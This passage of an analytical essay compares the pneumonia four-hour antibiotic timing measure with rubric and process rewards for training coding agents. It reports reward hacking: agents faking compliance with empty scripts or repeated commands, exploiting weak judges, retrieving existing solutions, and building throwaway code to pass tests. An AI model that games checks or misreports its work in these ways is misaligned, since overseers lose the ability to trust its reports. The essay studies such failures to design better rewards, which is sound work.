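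The score was the share of pneumonia patients who received their first antibiotic within four hours of arrival. The Joint Commission's *Initial Antibiotic Received Within 4 Hours of Hospital Arrival*, a later version of the specification, notes that any antibiotic counted, even one that guidelines didn't recommend for pneumonia. The score covered only patients who left hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis, so it excluded someone who received antibiotics but turned out to have heart failure.

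This gave hospitals an incentive to treat patients before diagnosing them. Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and breathlessness, and 60 of them have pneumonia. Doctors can diagnose 40 of these cases within four hours, but the other 20 take longer. A hospital that waits for a diagnosis scores 40 out of 60, or 67%. A hospital that gives everyone an antibiotic at the door scores 100%, and the 40 people it treats unnecessarily don't affect its score.

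### The evidence for four hours

*Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined the records of 18,209 people over 65 who entered hospital with pneumonia in 1998 and 1999. Among the 13,771 who had not already taken antibiotics, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. After adjustment for severity of illness, early treatment was associated with 15% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 24%).

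If early treatment caused the unadjusted difference, treating about 91 patients within four hours instead of later would prevent one death. Medicare paid for more than 600,000 hospital stays for pneumonia each year, so even an effect this small would have been worth pursuing. An earlier Medicare study by Meehan and colleagues had found a similar reduction in deaths among patients treated within eight hours.

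But nobody had assigned patients to early or late treatment, and doctors treat obvious cases faster. Miller, summarising a 2006 study by Waterer and colleagues, lists confusion, the absence of fever and greater age as factors associated with delay. Patients like these may be more likely to die no matter when treatment starts. Pines's review for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, *The Measurement of Time to Antibiotics for Admitted Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2009), suggests that such differences could explain the association in the Medicare records. Adjusting for severity corrects only for differences that the records capture.

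Faster antibiotics have also been associated with a higher death rate. In *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* (2026), 26.1% of intensive-care patients treated within three hours died, compared with 21.5% of those treated later. The study had no measure of severity, and doctors may have treated the sickest patients first.

Other research on the four-hour limit was just as inconsistent. In *Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy*, Yu and Wyer (2008) found 13 observational studies. One weak study associated early treatment with 76% lower odds of death. The only prospective study that adjusted for severity with a standard index associated it with roughly double the odds of death, though the estimate was very imprecise. Yu and Wyer still encouraged prompt treatment for confirmed pneumonia, but concluded that the evidence didn't justify giving the four-hour limit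 such priority.

### Less accurate diagnoses at two hospitals

Two studies each compared patients at a single hospital before and after the change. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) covered 518 people admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first halves of 2003 and 2005. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) covered 548 such patients at a Baltimore hospital, some admitted when the limit was eight hours and the rest a year later, when it was four. *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* (O'Reilly, 2008) gives their figures for diagnostic accuracy at admission.

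| Study | Measure | Before | Under the four-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanwar and colleagues | Treated within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Kanwar and colleagues | No sign of pneumonia on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Kanwar and colleagues | Final diagnosis of pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Welker and colleagues | Average time to first antibiotic | 167 minutes | 158 minutes |
| Welker and colleagues | Met criteria for pneumonia at admission | 45.9% | 33.8% |
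| Welker and colleagues | Met criteria for pneumonia at discharge | 62.0% | 53.9% |

At the first hospital, treatment became faster but diagnoses became less reliable. The percentages imply that admissions with a pneumonia diagnosis rose from 199 to 319, and that about 37 of the additional 120 were confirmed cases. Patients also received more antibiotics on average.

Doctors at the Baltimore hospital diagnosed pneumonia less accurately and gave antibiotics hardly any faster. The share of patients who failed the criteria for pneumonia at admission rose from 54.1% to 66.2%, an increase of just over a fifth. The odds of meeting the criteria fell by 39%, which O'Reilly misreported as doctors becoming 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia. Neither study had a comparison hospital without the rule, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

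Surveys make the rule a more plausible cause. Pines describes a survey of 121 emergency doctors in North Carolina, in which 55% said that, to comply with the guidelines, they had prescribed antibiotics to patients they didn't believe had pneumonia. In another survey, which Pines helped to conduct, 37% of emergency departments at teaching hospitals had a policy of giving antibiotics before the X-ray results arrived, and 41% moved patients with suspected pneumonia ahead of others. Pines also cites a study of hospitals in a pay-for-performance scheme. Those with better timing scores gave more antibiotics to patients with asthma, heart failure or chronic lung disease, which antibiotics don't treat.

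Unnecessary antibiotics can cause direct harm. O'Reilly mentions a 2007 study that linked heavy antibiotic use under the rule to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, at a small rural hospital.

### Did fewer patients die?

The most informative study in Pines's review is a British one by Barlow and colleagues, because it included a comparison hospital. A programme to speed up treatment raised the share of patients who received an appropriate antibiotic within four hours from 33% to 56%, while the share in the comparison hospital rose from 32% to 36%. The study found no difference in death rates.

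Speed may still have a benefit. If Houck and colleagues' unadjusted difference were entirely causal, treating another 23% of patients early would lower the death rate by only about 0.25 percentage points, which a study of this size could easily miss. Kanwar and colleagues also found no significant difference in mortality, but their study was much smaller.

An earlier programme in Connecticut seemed to reduce the death rate from 15.3% to 11.3%, but the later patients were less ill, and after adjustment the difference almost disappeared. The four-hour rule could mislead in the same way. If doctors diagnose pneumonia in healthier people, the death rate among patients with that diagnosis falls even if nobody's chances of survival have improved.

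### Little sign of harm nationally

*Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence against widespread harm. It covers a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting began and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither change was significant. Hospitals with better scores also had shorter waits for everyone.

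If the number of true cases had stayed the same, a loss of accuracy as large as the one Kanwar and colleagues found would have raised the national rate of diagnosis from 10% to about 13%. The national figures make it unlikely that most hospitals reacted that strongly, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Friedberg and colleagues couldn't check whether the diagnoses were correct. They also left out patients who came in with less specific symptoms such as confusion or fever, who are among the hardest to diagnose quickly. They couldn't identify hospitals that were paid directly for good scores, where the pressure may have been greater.

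Dale Bratzler, one of Houck's co-authors, gave two different accounts of the problem. *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours* (2007) reports Bratzler's explanation that, to meet the target, hospitals had given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. Responding to the Baltimore study the following year, Bratzler told O'Reilly the argument that the measure pushed doctors towards diagnosing pneumonia "makes no sense at all". Bratzler also said that evidence from one hospital couldn't establish a systematic problem.

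### Six hours, then withdrawal

The hospital measure first appeared in October 2003, five months before Houck and colleagues published their paper. But some of them had presented related work at a conference in 2001. Hospitals' public scores covered patients treated from January 2004.

The change to six hours came in stages. The National Quality Forum, which endorses healthcare measures, switched its endorsement to six hours in April 2007 because of unintended consequences and to match newer clinical guidelines, according to a CMS memo, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008). The Joint Commission's change took effect in October 2007, according to *You now have 2 extra hours for antibiotics* (2008). CMS announced that its public reports would use six hours from March 2008, but the formal rules took longer to change, and it retired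 the four-hour version only for patients discharged from 1 January 2009.

The Joint Commission and CMS also added an exception for patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. Bratzler dated the exception to 2005, but the 2007 newsletter described it as new.

The six-hour version lasted three more years. *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures* (2011) reports that CMS decided on 1 August 2011 to drop it, starting with discharges on 31 December. Inappropriate diagnoses continued after the rule ended. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12.0% of patients treated for pneumonia at 48 Michigan hospitals between 2017 and 2020 didn't meet the criteria for it. Some newer measures target overtreatment rather than delay. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3671* describes one that counts inappropriate diagnoses of pneumonia, and *Electronic Clinical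 Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) tests two that count excessive treatment.

### Medical measures with better support

The failure of one measure isn't an argument against all of them. Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010), in *Accountability Measures*, propose four conditions that a measure of medical practice should meet before anyone attaches public scores or money to it:

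1. Strong research, from more than one study, shows that the practice improves patients' health.
2. The measure captures whether staff really carried out the practice.
3. Few other steps have to go right before the patient benefits.
4. The measure has little or no chance of causing harm.

Chassin and colleagues judge that 22 of the 28 core measures the Joint Commission shared with Medicare meet all four criteria. One measures the share of eligible heart attack patients who are prescribed beta-blockers, heart drugs supported by randomised trials, when they leave hospital. That share rose from 87.3% in 2002 to 98.3% in 2009. Almost every hospital took part in the scoring, so Chassin and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise would have happened without it.

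They reject antibiotic timing because it fails the fourth condition, though they accept that some evidence favours early treatment. Yu and Wyer's review suggests that it also fails the first. Another measure, whether heart-failure patients received instructions before going home, fails the second condition because hospitals could earn credit by ticking a box. Other researchers found no relationship between hospitals' scores on this measure and how many patients had to return. Giving instructions had good evidence behind it, but the score couldn't distinguish useful instructions from empty compliance.

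### What carries over to coding agents

A designer might notice that successful trajectories usually contain a reproduction script and decide to reward writing one. That would repeat the reasoning behind the four-hour rule, with the same risk that easy cases explain the correlation. Wachter, Flanders and colleagues (2008), in *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia*, also warn about applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one. Houck and colleagues studied people who had pneumonia, but the rule affected doctors who didn't yet know whether their patients had it. Similarly, most training sets contain bugs that developers have already confirmed and fixed, while an agent at work will also receive mistaken reports and bugs it can't reproduce.

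The rule also put the most pressure on hospitals in difficult cases. Before the rule existed, 60.9% of patients in Houck and colleagues' sample already received antibiotics within four hours. Hospitals could raise their scores only by treating the others faster, including those whose diagnosis was unclear. A reward for reproducing bugs would likewise change behaviour mainly on issues where agents sometimes skip that step, such as intermittent crashes, and reproduction may be least worthwhile there.

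Exceptions can relieve some of this pressure, and ByteDance's workflow already includes one by asking for a reproduction script only "if feasible". But an agent could learn to call a bug infeasible to reproduce to avoid the work, just as a hospital could record uncertainty to remove slow cases from its score. Chassin and colleagues thought the antibiotic measure remained fundamentally flawed even with its exception. Wachter and colleagues suggest rewarding bands of performance instead of demanding perfection. A designer could likewise stop increasing the reward once an agent reproduces bugs on most issues, so the agent gains nothing by forcing the practice onto the rest.

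### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents are much easier to experiment on than hospitals. A designer can train two copies of a model, one with the disputed criterion and one without, and compare them on thousands of tasks within days. Doctors can't treat the same patient both ways, and the antibiotic measure was withdrawn more than eight years after it was published. If the designer finds that a criterion is harmful before the agent is in use, they can discard that version and train another.

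Fast experiments help only if they measure the right results. The antibiotic score couldn't measure harm to people without pneumonia, and researchers found that harm by checking diagnoses and asking doctors. A comparison based only on hidden tests would also leave out the time reviewers spend on unnecessary test files.

A badly chosen training criterion could also alter an agent's habits more thoroughly than the four-hour rule altered doctors', because reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Medicare's penalty was for failing to report, and an individual doctor could still decide to wait for an X-ray. Doctors complained about the rule in surveys and journals, and a designer can't count on similar complaints from an agent. But the designer does have a full record of every attempt, which hospital regulators never had.

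## What a reward for a disputed practice teaches an agent

Hospitals responded to the antibiotic score in ways its designers hadn't intended, and a simple formula helps predict when a coding agent might also respond in unintended ways. The weight on a practice determines how many correct repairs the designer will give up to see agents follow it, but in one common form of training, even a small weight can have a large effect. In experiments with rubric rewards, mostly outside programming, models also learned to satisfy a judge without doing better work. There is still a serious case for rewarding some conventions, because hidden tests miss qualities that matter to the people who maintain and audit code.

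### The price of a practice

Suppose each attempt earns:

*reward = pass + w × practice*

Here *pass* is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they don't, and *practice* is 1 if the judge finds that the agent followed the practice and 0 otherwise. The agent passes with probability *p₁* when it follows the practice and *p₀* when it doesn't. Its average reward is therefore *p₁ + w* with the practice and *p₀* without it, so following the practice pays better when:

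*w > p₀ − p₁*

The right-hand side is how much the practice lowers the pass probability. The weight *w* is the largest reduction the designer will accept in return for the practice. With *w* = 0.1, training favours a practice that lowers the chance of a correct repair by 9 percentage points, but not one that lowers it by 11.

If the practice raises the pass probability, the right-hand side is negative, and an agent that learns perfectly will adopt the practice without a bonus. A designer who adds a bonus because the practice helps agents fix bugs therefore counts that benefit twice. A better reason for a bonus is that the practice has benefits the hidden tests don't measure, in which case *w* should reflect what those benefits are worth compared with a working repair. Another is that the agent tries the practice too rarely during training to learn its value.

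The size of the reward matters most when a practice helps on some issues and hurts on others. In a hypothetical set of 100 training issues, 70 are crashes that happen every time and 30 are intermittent. Reproducing the bug first raises the pass rate on the repeatable crashes from 50% to 55%, but lowers it on the intermittent ones from 40% to 25% because it uses up the agent's steps.

| Agent's habit | Repeatable crashes fixed | Intermittent crashes fixed | Total |
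|---|---|---|---|
| Never reproduces | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Always reproduces | 38.5 | 7.5 | 46 |
| Reproduces only repeatable crashes | 38.5 | 12 | 50.5 |

The selective habit earns the most reward with no bonus, and continues to do so until *w* reaches 0.15, the loss from reproducing intermittent crashes. Above that, always reproducing earns the most, and the agent fixes fewer bugs than if it had never reproduced any. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of crash apart in advance, it has to either always reproduce or never reproduce, and a weight just above 0.01 is enough to make always reproducing earn more.

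Granting the bonus only when the tests pass can make the agent less willing to give up repairs for it. Following the practice then earns more reward on average when *w > p₀/p₁ − 1*. For the intermittent crashes, that threshold is 0.40/0.25 − 1 = 0.6, four times as high as before.

### How a tiny weight can have a large effect

These thresholds assume that training uses the rewards as they are. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation, as Orchard does, can cancel *w* when every attempt passes or when every attempt fails.

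If eight attempts all pass and four of them use the practice, those four earn 1 + *w* and the other four earn 1. The average is 1 + *w*/2 and every reward differs from it by *w*/2, so the standard deviation is also *w*/2. The advantages are therefore +1 for the attempts with the practice and −1 for the others, whether *w* is 0.5 or 0.001.

Suppose four attempts pass and four fail, *w* is 0.2, and the practice is unrelated to success. The average reward is then 0.6, and the standard deviation is about 0.51.

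| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two pass with the practice | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| Two pass without it | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Two fail with it | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| Two fail without it | 0.0 | −1.18 |

Attempts that follow the practice now have an average advantage of about +0.2, and the others about −0.2. Success matters about five times as much as following the practice, which is what the designer intended.

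The difference can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a practice lowers the pass rate on easy issues from 99% to 94%, and *w* is 0.01. The drop in pass rate is five times *w*, so the agent should skip the practice. But if four of the eight attempts in each group use it, all eight pass in about 75% of groups, and the attempts that used the practice get the full advantage of +1. Most of the remaining groups contain one failure, by an attempt that used the practice, and the average advantage of the attempts that used it is only about −0.4. Training would therefore push the agent firmly towards the practice.

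Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for a small bonus in mathematics training. Their bonus changes a reward by at most 0.05, too little to rank a disfavoured answer above a favoured one, but they point out that preserving this order doesn't determine how strongly the bonus affects training. They also warn that the answers in a group may all agree and still be wrong. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, reach the same result for a penalty on unnecessary reasoning. In their experiments the size of the penalty still mattered overall, presumably because many groups contained both right and wrong answers. Coding agents may have fewer such groups, since Song and colleagues found mixed results on only a minority of issues.

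Orchard trained only on balanced groups in its outcome-reward run. This limits the problem because differences in test results then account for most of the standard deviation, but it discards the all-failing groups that process rewards were meant to make useful for training.

Another remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation. The practice's advantage in the all-passing group is then *w*/2, so a small weight stays small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved quality and variety when the reward was noisy, as a judge's scores usually are. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the judge's random errors along with its real preferences. *GDPO* (2026) keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately before adding them. If the designer multiplies by *w* after that step, the weight still controls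 the size of the practice's advantage in every group.

### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

A designer who only wants the agent to discover a useful habit may not have to sacrifice correctness. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing the best way to behave.

Many plausible rewards fail this test. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap. A coding agent that earns a bonus for every test run has a similar reason to keep running tests.

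Ng and colleagues' solution gives each state of the task a number called its potential, Φ. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* earns the extra reward:

*F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, a cyclist who returns to the same state has gained nothing, because the losses on the way back equal the gains on the way out.

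According to the theorem, exactly the same policies are best with and without this reward, under certain conditions. The extra reward must have this form for every move and use the same γ as the task. The potential may depend only on the state, so if it rises when the agent reproduces a bug, the state must record that the agent has done so. When γ = 1, every attempt must also end eventually, the final state must have a potential of zero, and no further reward may follow. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other form of extra reward may change the best policy.

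Potential-based shaping can't change which action is best in a state, because it lowers the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(*s*). Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with the potentials as first guesses of how good each state is. Shaping can therefore speed up learning when the guesses are good, and the learner can correct bad guesses through experience.

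For the `kernS` bug, a designer might set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has reproduced the crash, and 0 when it submits. With γ = 1, reproducing the crash earns 0.2 immediately and submitting subtracts it. If the designer forgets the subtraction, the agent keeps the 0.2, which has the same effect as the original bonus.

Unfortunately, shaping does nothing in a training procedure that gives each attempt a single total score. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to:

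*(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_end − Φ_last) = Φ_end − Φ₀ = −Φ₀*

All attempts at an issue start in the same state, so potential-based shaping changes each attempt's total reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that change. Such shaping can help only if training credits individual actions. Ma (2026) planned to use it in *SciencePRM*, a student project at Stanford, but abandoned it for this reason.

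### Empty compliance

A judge gives the same bonus, *w*, for genuine compliance and for empty compliance that it mistakes for the practice. Whatever the size of *w*, the choice between them therefore depends only on how each affects the pass rate. In the earlier example, trying to reproduce an intermittent crash lowers the pass probability by 15 points. A script that merely prints an error message might lower it by 1 point. If the judge accepts the script, an agent with *w* = 0.1 does best to write it, and doubling *w* leaves the script's advantage over genuine reproduction unchanged.

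*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes this risk in agents that earn rewards for following a workflow. If a criterion calls for repeated attempts to fix and retry, an agent can mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command several times. The paper calls such actions "ritualistic behaviors" and counters them with automatic checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. These checks can only subtract from the reward, so an agent can't earn anything by gaming them.

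Research agents that use search engines and other tools have a similar problem, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls tool-call hacking. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as meeting a procedural requirement without really using what the tool returns. A debugging agent would do the same if it ran a reproduction script and then ignored the output when editing the code.

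### Extra work that changes nothing

An agent can also genuinely follow a practice without improving its work. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), several studies found that models trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, which raised their reward without improving their answers.

Chang and colleagues measured this kind of checking in reasoning models. Nearly 45% of the models' reasoning came after they first reached a complete answer, and they spent most of it rechecking that answer. The checks seldom changed anything. In one small model, the first answer matched the final one about 96% of the time. Some checking did harm, because the model ran out of space before it could submit. Of the attempts it failed to finish, 23% already contained the right answer.

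Penalising only the reasoning after the first complete answer roughly halved the length of this model's responses, while its average accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. Part of that gain probably came from responses finishing within the length limit. Chang and colleagues distinguish rechecking a finished answer from checking intermediate steps, and they don't conclude that checking is useless. A mathematics model also can't learn much by rereading its own work, whereas a coding agent gets new information when it runs a test.

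The number of tests is still a poor basis for a reward. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, checks whether a model's tests catch deliberately broken code. Better models wrote fewer and more precise tests, so a bonus for each test would reward what weaker models do.

### Correct repairs that break with custom

A bonus for one way of working also penalises the others. Suppose eight attempts pass and seven of them use the practice. After normalisation, each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.4, while the one that doesn't use it gets −2.6, regardless of *w*. Training then discourages that successful repair more strongly than it encourages any of the others. GPT-5.2 rarely creates test files and repairs bugs about as well as models that often do, so this kind of training could remove an efficient habit.

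*Rewarding the Rare* (2026), by contrast, gives more credit in training to correct solutions whose plans are unusual among the attempts at the same problem. A judge model groups the attempts by their overall plan. The paper argues that ordinary reinforcement learning raises the success rate of single attempts but reduces the variety of strategies. Users who sample several solutions to a hard problem then gain less from the extra attempts.

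*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models also lose variety when training rewards only correct answers, and that the loss spreads to problems they haven't solved. However, an outcome reward gives two successful strategies the same reward, and the more common one tends to spread, whereas with a practice reward, designers choose in advance which one to favor.

### Judges that reward appearance

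The most detailed evidence on how models exploit rubrics comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, the researchers measured the share, by weight, that all three graders rejected.

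| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the model learned late in training was how to get credit it hadn't earned. The judge's most common error was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the model had met only one. "Wrote a reproduction script and confirmed that it fails for the reported reason" also has two requirements, and a weak judge may give credit for the script alone.

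A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same graders preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and under 9% on errors or faults to avoid. They acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they trained only one model in each setting.

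Orchard's rubric has the same tendency. Its safeguards against empty tests might stop the cruder tricks, but its judge could still give too little weight to unlisted faults, such as a fix that is hard to read.

Work that a judge rates higher may not be better training material. Gwak and Ritter compared two ways of choosing among correct solutions to mathematics problems. One favoured solutions the model had written with confidence, and an independent judge rated these above a random selection. The other favoured a particular pattern of uncertainty, and the judge rated its choices slightly below a random selection. Giving these lower-rated solutions more weight in training still raised average accuracy by 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.4) over weighting all correct solutions equally.

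Designers have some ways to detect these problems. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases and observe when the model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a second, stronger judge grade the model every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the model is learning to satisfy the judge used in training, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more generous. Some failures happen quickly enough to be obvious, as in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), where a reward for each turn of a discussion between models made training collapse within 30 steps.

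### The case for rewarding convention

Hidden tests don't measure everything a designer wants, so these risks don't justify relying on outcome rewards alone. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that tests cover only a small part of what people intend. They show whether a patch passes, but not whether the agent produced it legitimately. In the team's training data, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so an outcome reward alone would encourage that form of cheating.

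The Qwen Team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for illegitimate behaviour in the trajectories. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of issues resolved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share resolved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. This is good evidence for judging how an agent works, but weaker evidence for rewarding a disputed practice, because few people dispute that an agent shouldn't copy the answer.

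Tests can also pass on software that nobody could maintain. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a reusable library. When they could check their work against the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. A reviewer who checked whether the demonstration used the library would have noticed. Code review exists partly to catch such problems, and an agent whose work is never reviewed has no incentive to avoid them.

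Conventions may also contain knowledge that no benchmark measures. A benchmark scores a patch as soon as the agent has written it, but programmers may have kept a habit because of failures that appeared years later, when someone else had to change the code, and they may no longer remember why. A designer who drops every practice without a measured effect on the pass rate could be discarding those lessons, and the damage would take years to appear. But a designer can't tell from a convention's age whether agents need it or how large *w* should be.

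Auditability is a more specific benefit. Someone who has to approve a repair can check it more easily if the record contains a test that failed before the edit and passed after it. That may be worth a few lost repairs in software for a bank or a hospital. But rewarding the record makes it less trustworthy, because an agent rewarded for looking careful will leave signs of care whether or not it was careful. The auditor then has to rerun the test, and the record is useful mainly because it makes that easy.

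### An experiment that rewarded sound method

Ma tested a reward for good method in the analysis of biological data, where some conventions have firm justifications. For example, an analyst who runs thousands of statistical tests has to correct for false positives that appear by chance. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote and ran its own analyses. One version was rewarded only for the correct final answer. Others also earned up to 0.2 per step, some for code that ran properly and others for both that and sound method. A small judge model scored the method in one version, and fixed rules scored it in another.

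| Reward | Correct answers at best point | Correct answers at end | Criteria met on a separate process rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 55.6% | 38.9% | 25% |
| Working code (rules) | 50.0% | 20.8% | 45% |
| Sound method (rules) | 44.4% | 33.3% | 48% |
| Sound method (judge model) | 52.8% | 36.1% | 52% |

With the judge model, the agent rewarded for its method gave about as many correct answers as the one rewarded for outcomes, and it scored twice as high on the process rubric, which was not used in training. The method reward also gave the agent something to learn from in all 60 training steps, while the outcome reward did so in about 37, because on the hardest tasks every attempt in a group often failed and earned the same reward.

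The experiment was small, with 24 test tasks and three runs of each version. The runs started from the same model, yet their average scores before any training ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%, so small differences in their final scores mean little.

The result on the process rubric has a more serious weakness. In a fifth version, the judge was supposed to score whether the code worked, but 98% of the time it returned no usable score. Ma accepts that this version had effectively no process reward, yet it still met 43% of the rubric's criteria. So most of the apparent gain over the outcome reward may have come from chance or from something other than rewarding good method.

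Success with the judge-model reward peaked at training step 20 in all three runs and then fell by almost a third. Ma attributes the fall to the agent improving its process score while neglecting the task, and suggests stopping training earlier. The reward formula may have contributed, because the bonus accumulates with every step the agent takes, so an agent could earn more by taking more steps. Ten well-scored steps could earn 2.0, twice the reward for the correct answer.

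## Criteria derived from outcomes instead of convention

A designer who doubts a convention can instead look for criteria in records of good and bad attempts. Systems built this way in 2026 have improved agents' results, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of a single criterion. Many of the criteria resemble existing conventions, partly because the models that propose them have already learned those conventions.

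### From leaderboard scores to criteria

Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPRA*, derived criteria for agents that build predictive models. Their tasks come from Kaggle, a website that ranks competitors by how well their predictions match hidden answers. They ran Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, five times on each of 38 fairly easy competitions, then derived the criteria in four steps:

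1. A program ranks the attempts at each task. The top group is roughly the best quarter, and the bottom group is the worst quarter plus any invalid submissions.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each attempt's transcript, the files it left behind and the agent's own summary. The judge knows whether the attempt did well, and lists two to six behaviours that plausibly explain the result, with quoted evidence.
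3. The program keeps only the good behaviours from top attempts and the faults from bottom attempts. This left 519 of the 906 behaviours.
4. The judge groups the remaining behaviours into a small set of criteria. It produced 17.

Naik and colleagues added two criteria of their own, to discourage the agent from repeating the same solution in every attempt.

Each criterion the judge writes must cover a single behaviour and name something observable, such as a submission file with missing rows. No two criteria may penalise the same behaviour, and together they should cover whatever separates strong attempts from weak ones. A good habit and the corresponding fault belong in one criterion. The judge prioritises behaviours that are common and correlate with the outcome, and drops rare ones. It also notes whether the evidence is in the files or only in the transcript, and describes when the agent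 satisfies or violates the criterion, when the criterion doesn't apply and when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

Some of these rules would improve a conventional rubric too. For example, limiting each criterion to a single behaviour rules out the two-part criteria that misled Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge. With a "not applicable" verdict, a criterion on bug reproduction could be waived for a crash that nobody can trigger reliably.

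### What the criteria achieved

AdaPRA uses its criteria to correct an agent while it works. Naik and colleagues leave training for future research. Every 10 or 20 turns, a supervisor, again Claude Sonnet 4.6, inspects the transcript and files and runs its own checks. It reports only the relevant criteria that the agent is probably failing. In one competition on spoken commands, a wrong file path made every recording load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". The transcript showed no error, but the supervisor detected that the predictions were identical for every clip.

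The supervisor can also add criteria for the current task. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts, where higher is better.

| Setup | 38 easier tasks | 54 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing harness | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| New harness that keeps files between attempts | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| New harness, supervisor with fixed criteria | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| New harness, supervisor that can add criteria | 69.0 | 36.1 |
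| The same, but the supervisor can't run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |

The full system gained 24.5 points on the easier tasks, but 16.3 of them came from the new harness. The fixed criteria added 6.5 points on the easier tasks and 6.3 on the harder ones, both statistically significant. The harder tasks are the better test because they were not used to derive the criteria. Many involve images, sound or molecules, while the easier ones mostly involve tables. Naik and colleagues conclude that the criteria carry over because they target the agent's faults, which appear in every subject. The full system also helped another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, although the criteria came from Qwen's attempts.

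These controlled comparisons show that the supervision as a whole helped, but not whether deriving the criteria from outcomes contributed. No condition tested the same supervisor with a conventional rubric or with no rubric, and a capable model that inspects files and suggests corrections might be useful in either case. Naik and colleagues did test a supervisor that judges each step without a rubric, and the agent did worse with it than with no supervision. But that supervisor was a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about rubrics.

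The agent also responded much better to some criteria than to others. On the harder tasks with fixed criteria, it resolved 83% of the warnings about faulty submission files within the same attempt, but only 16% of those about trying too few kinds of model. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from catching errors, and less from changing how the agent generally worked.

### Which behaviours predict success in coding?

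*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied people's everyday work with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. It divided their conversations with the agent into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it is finished.

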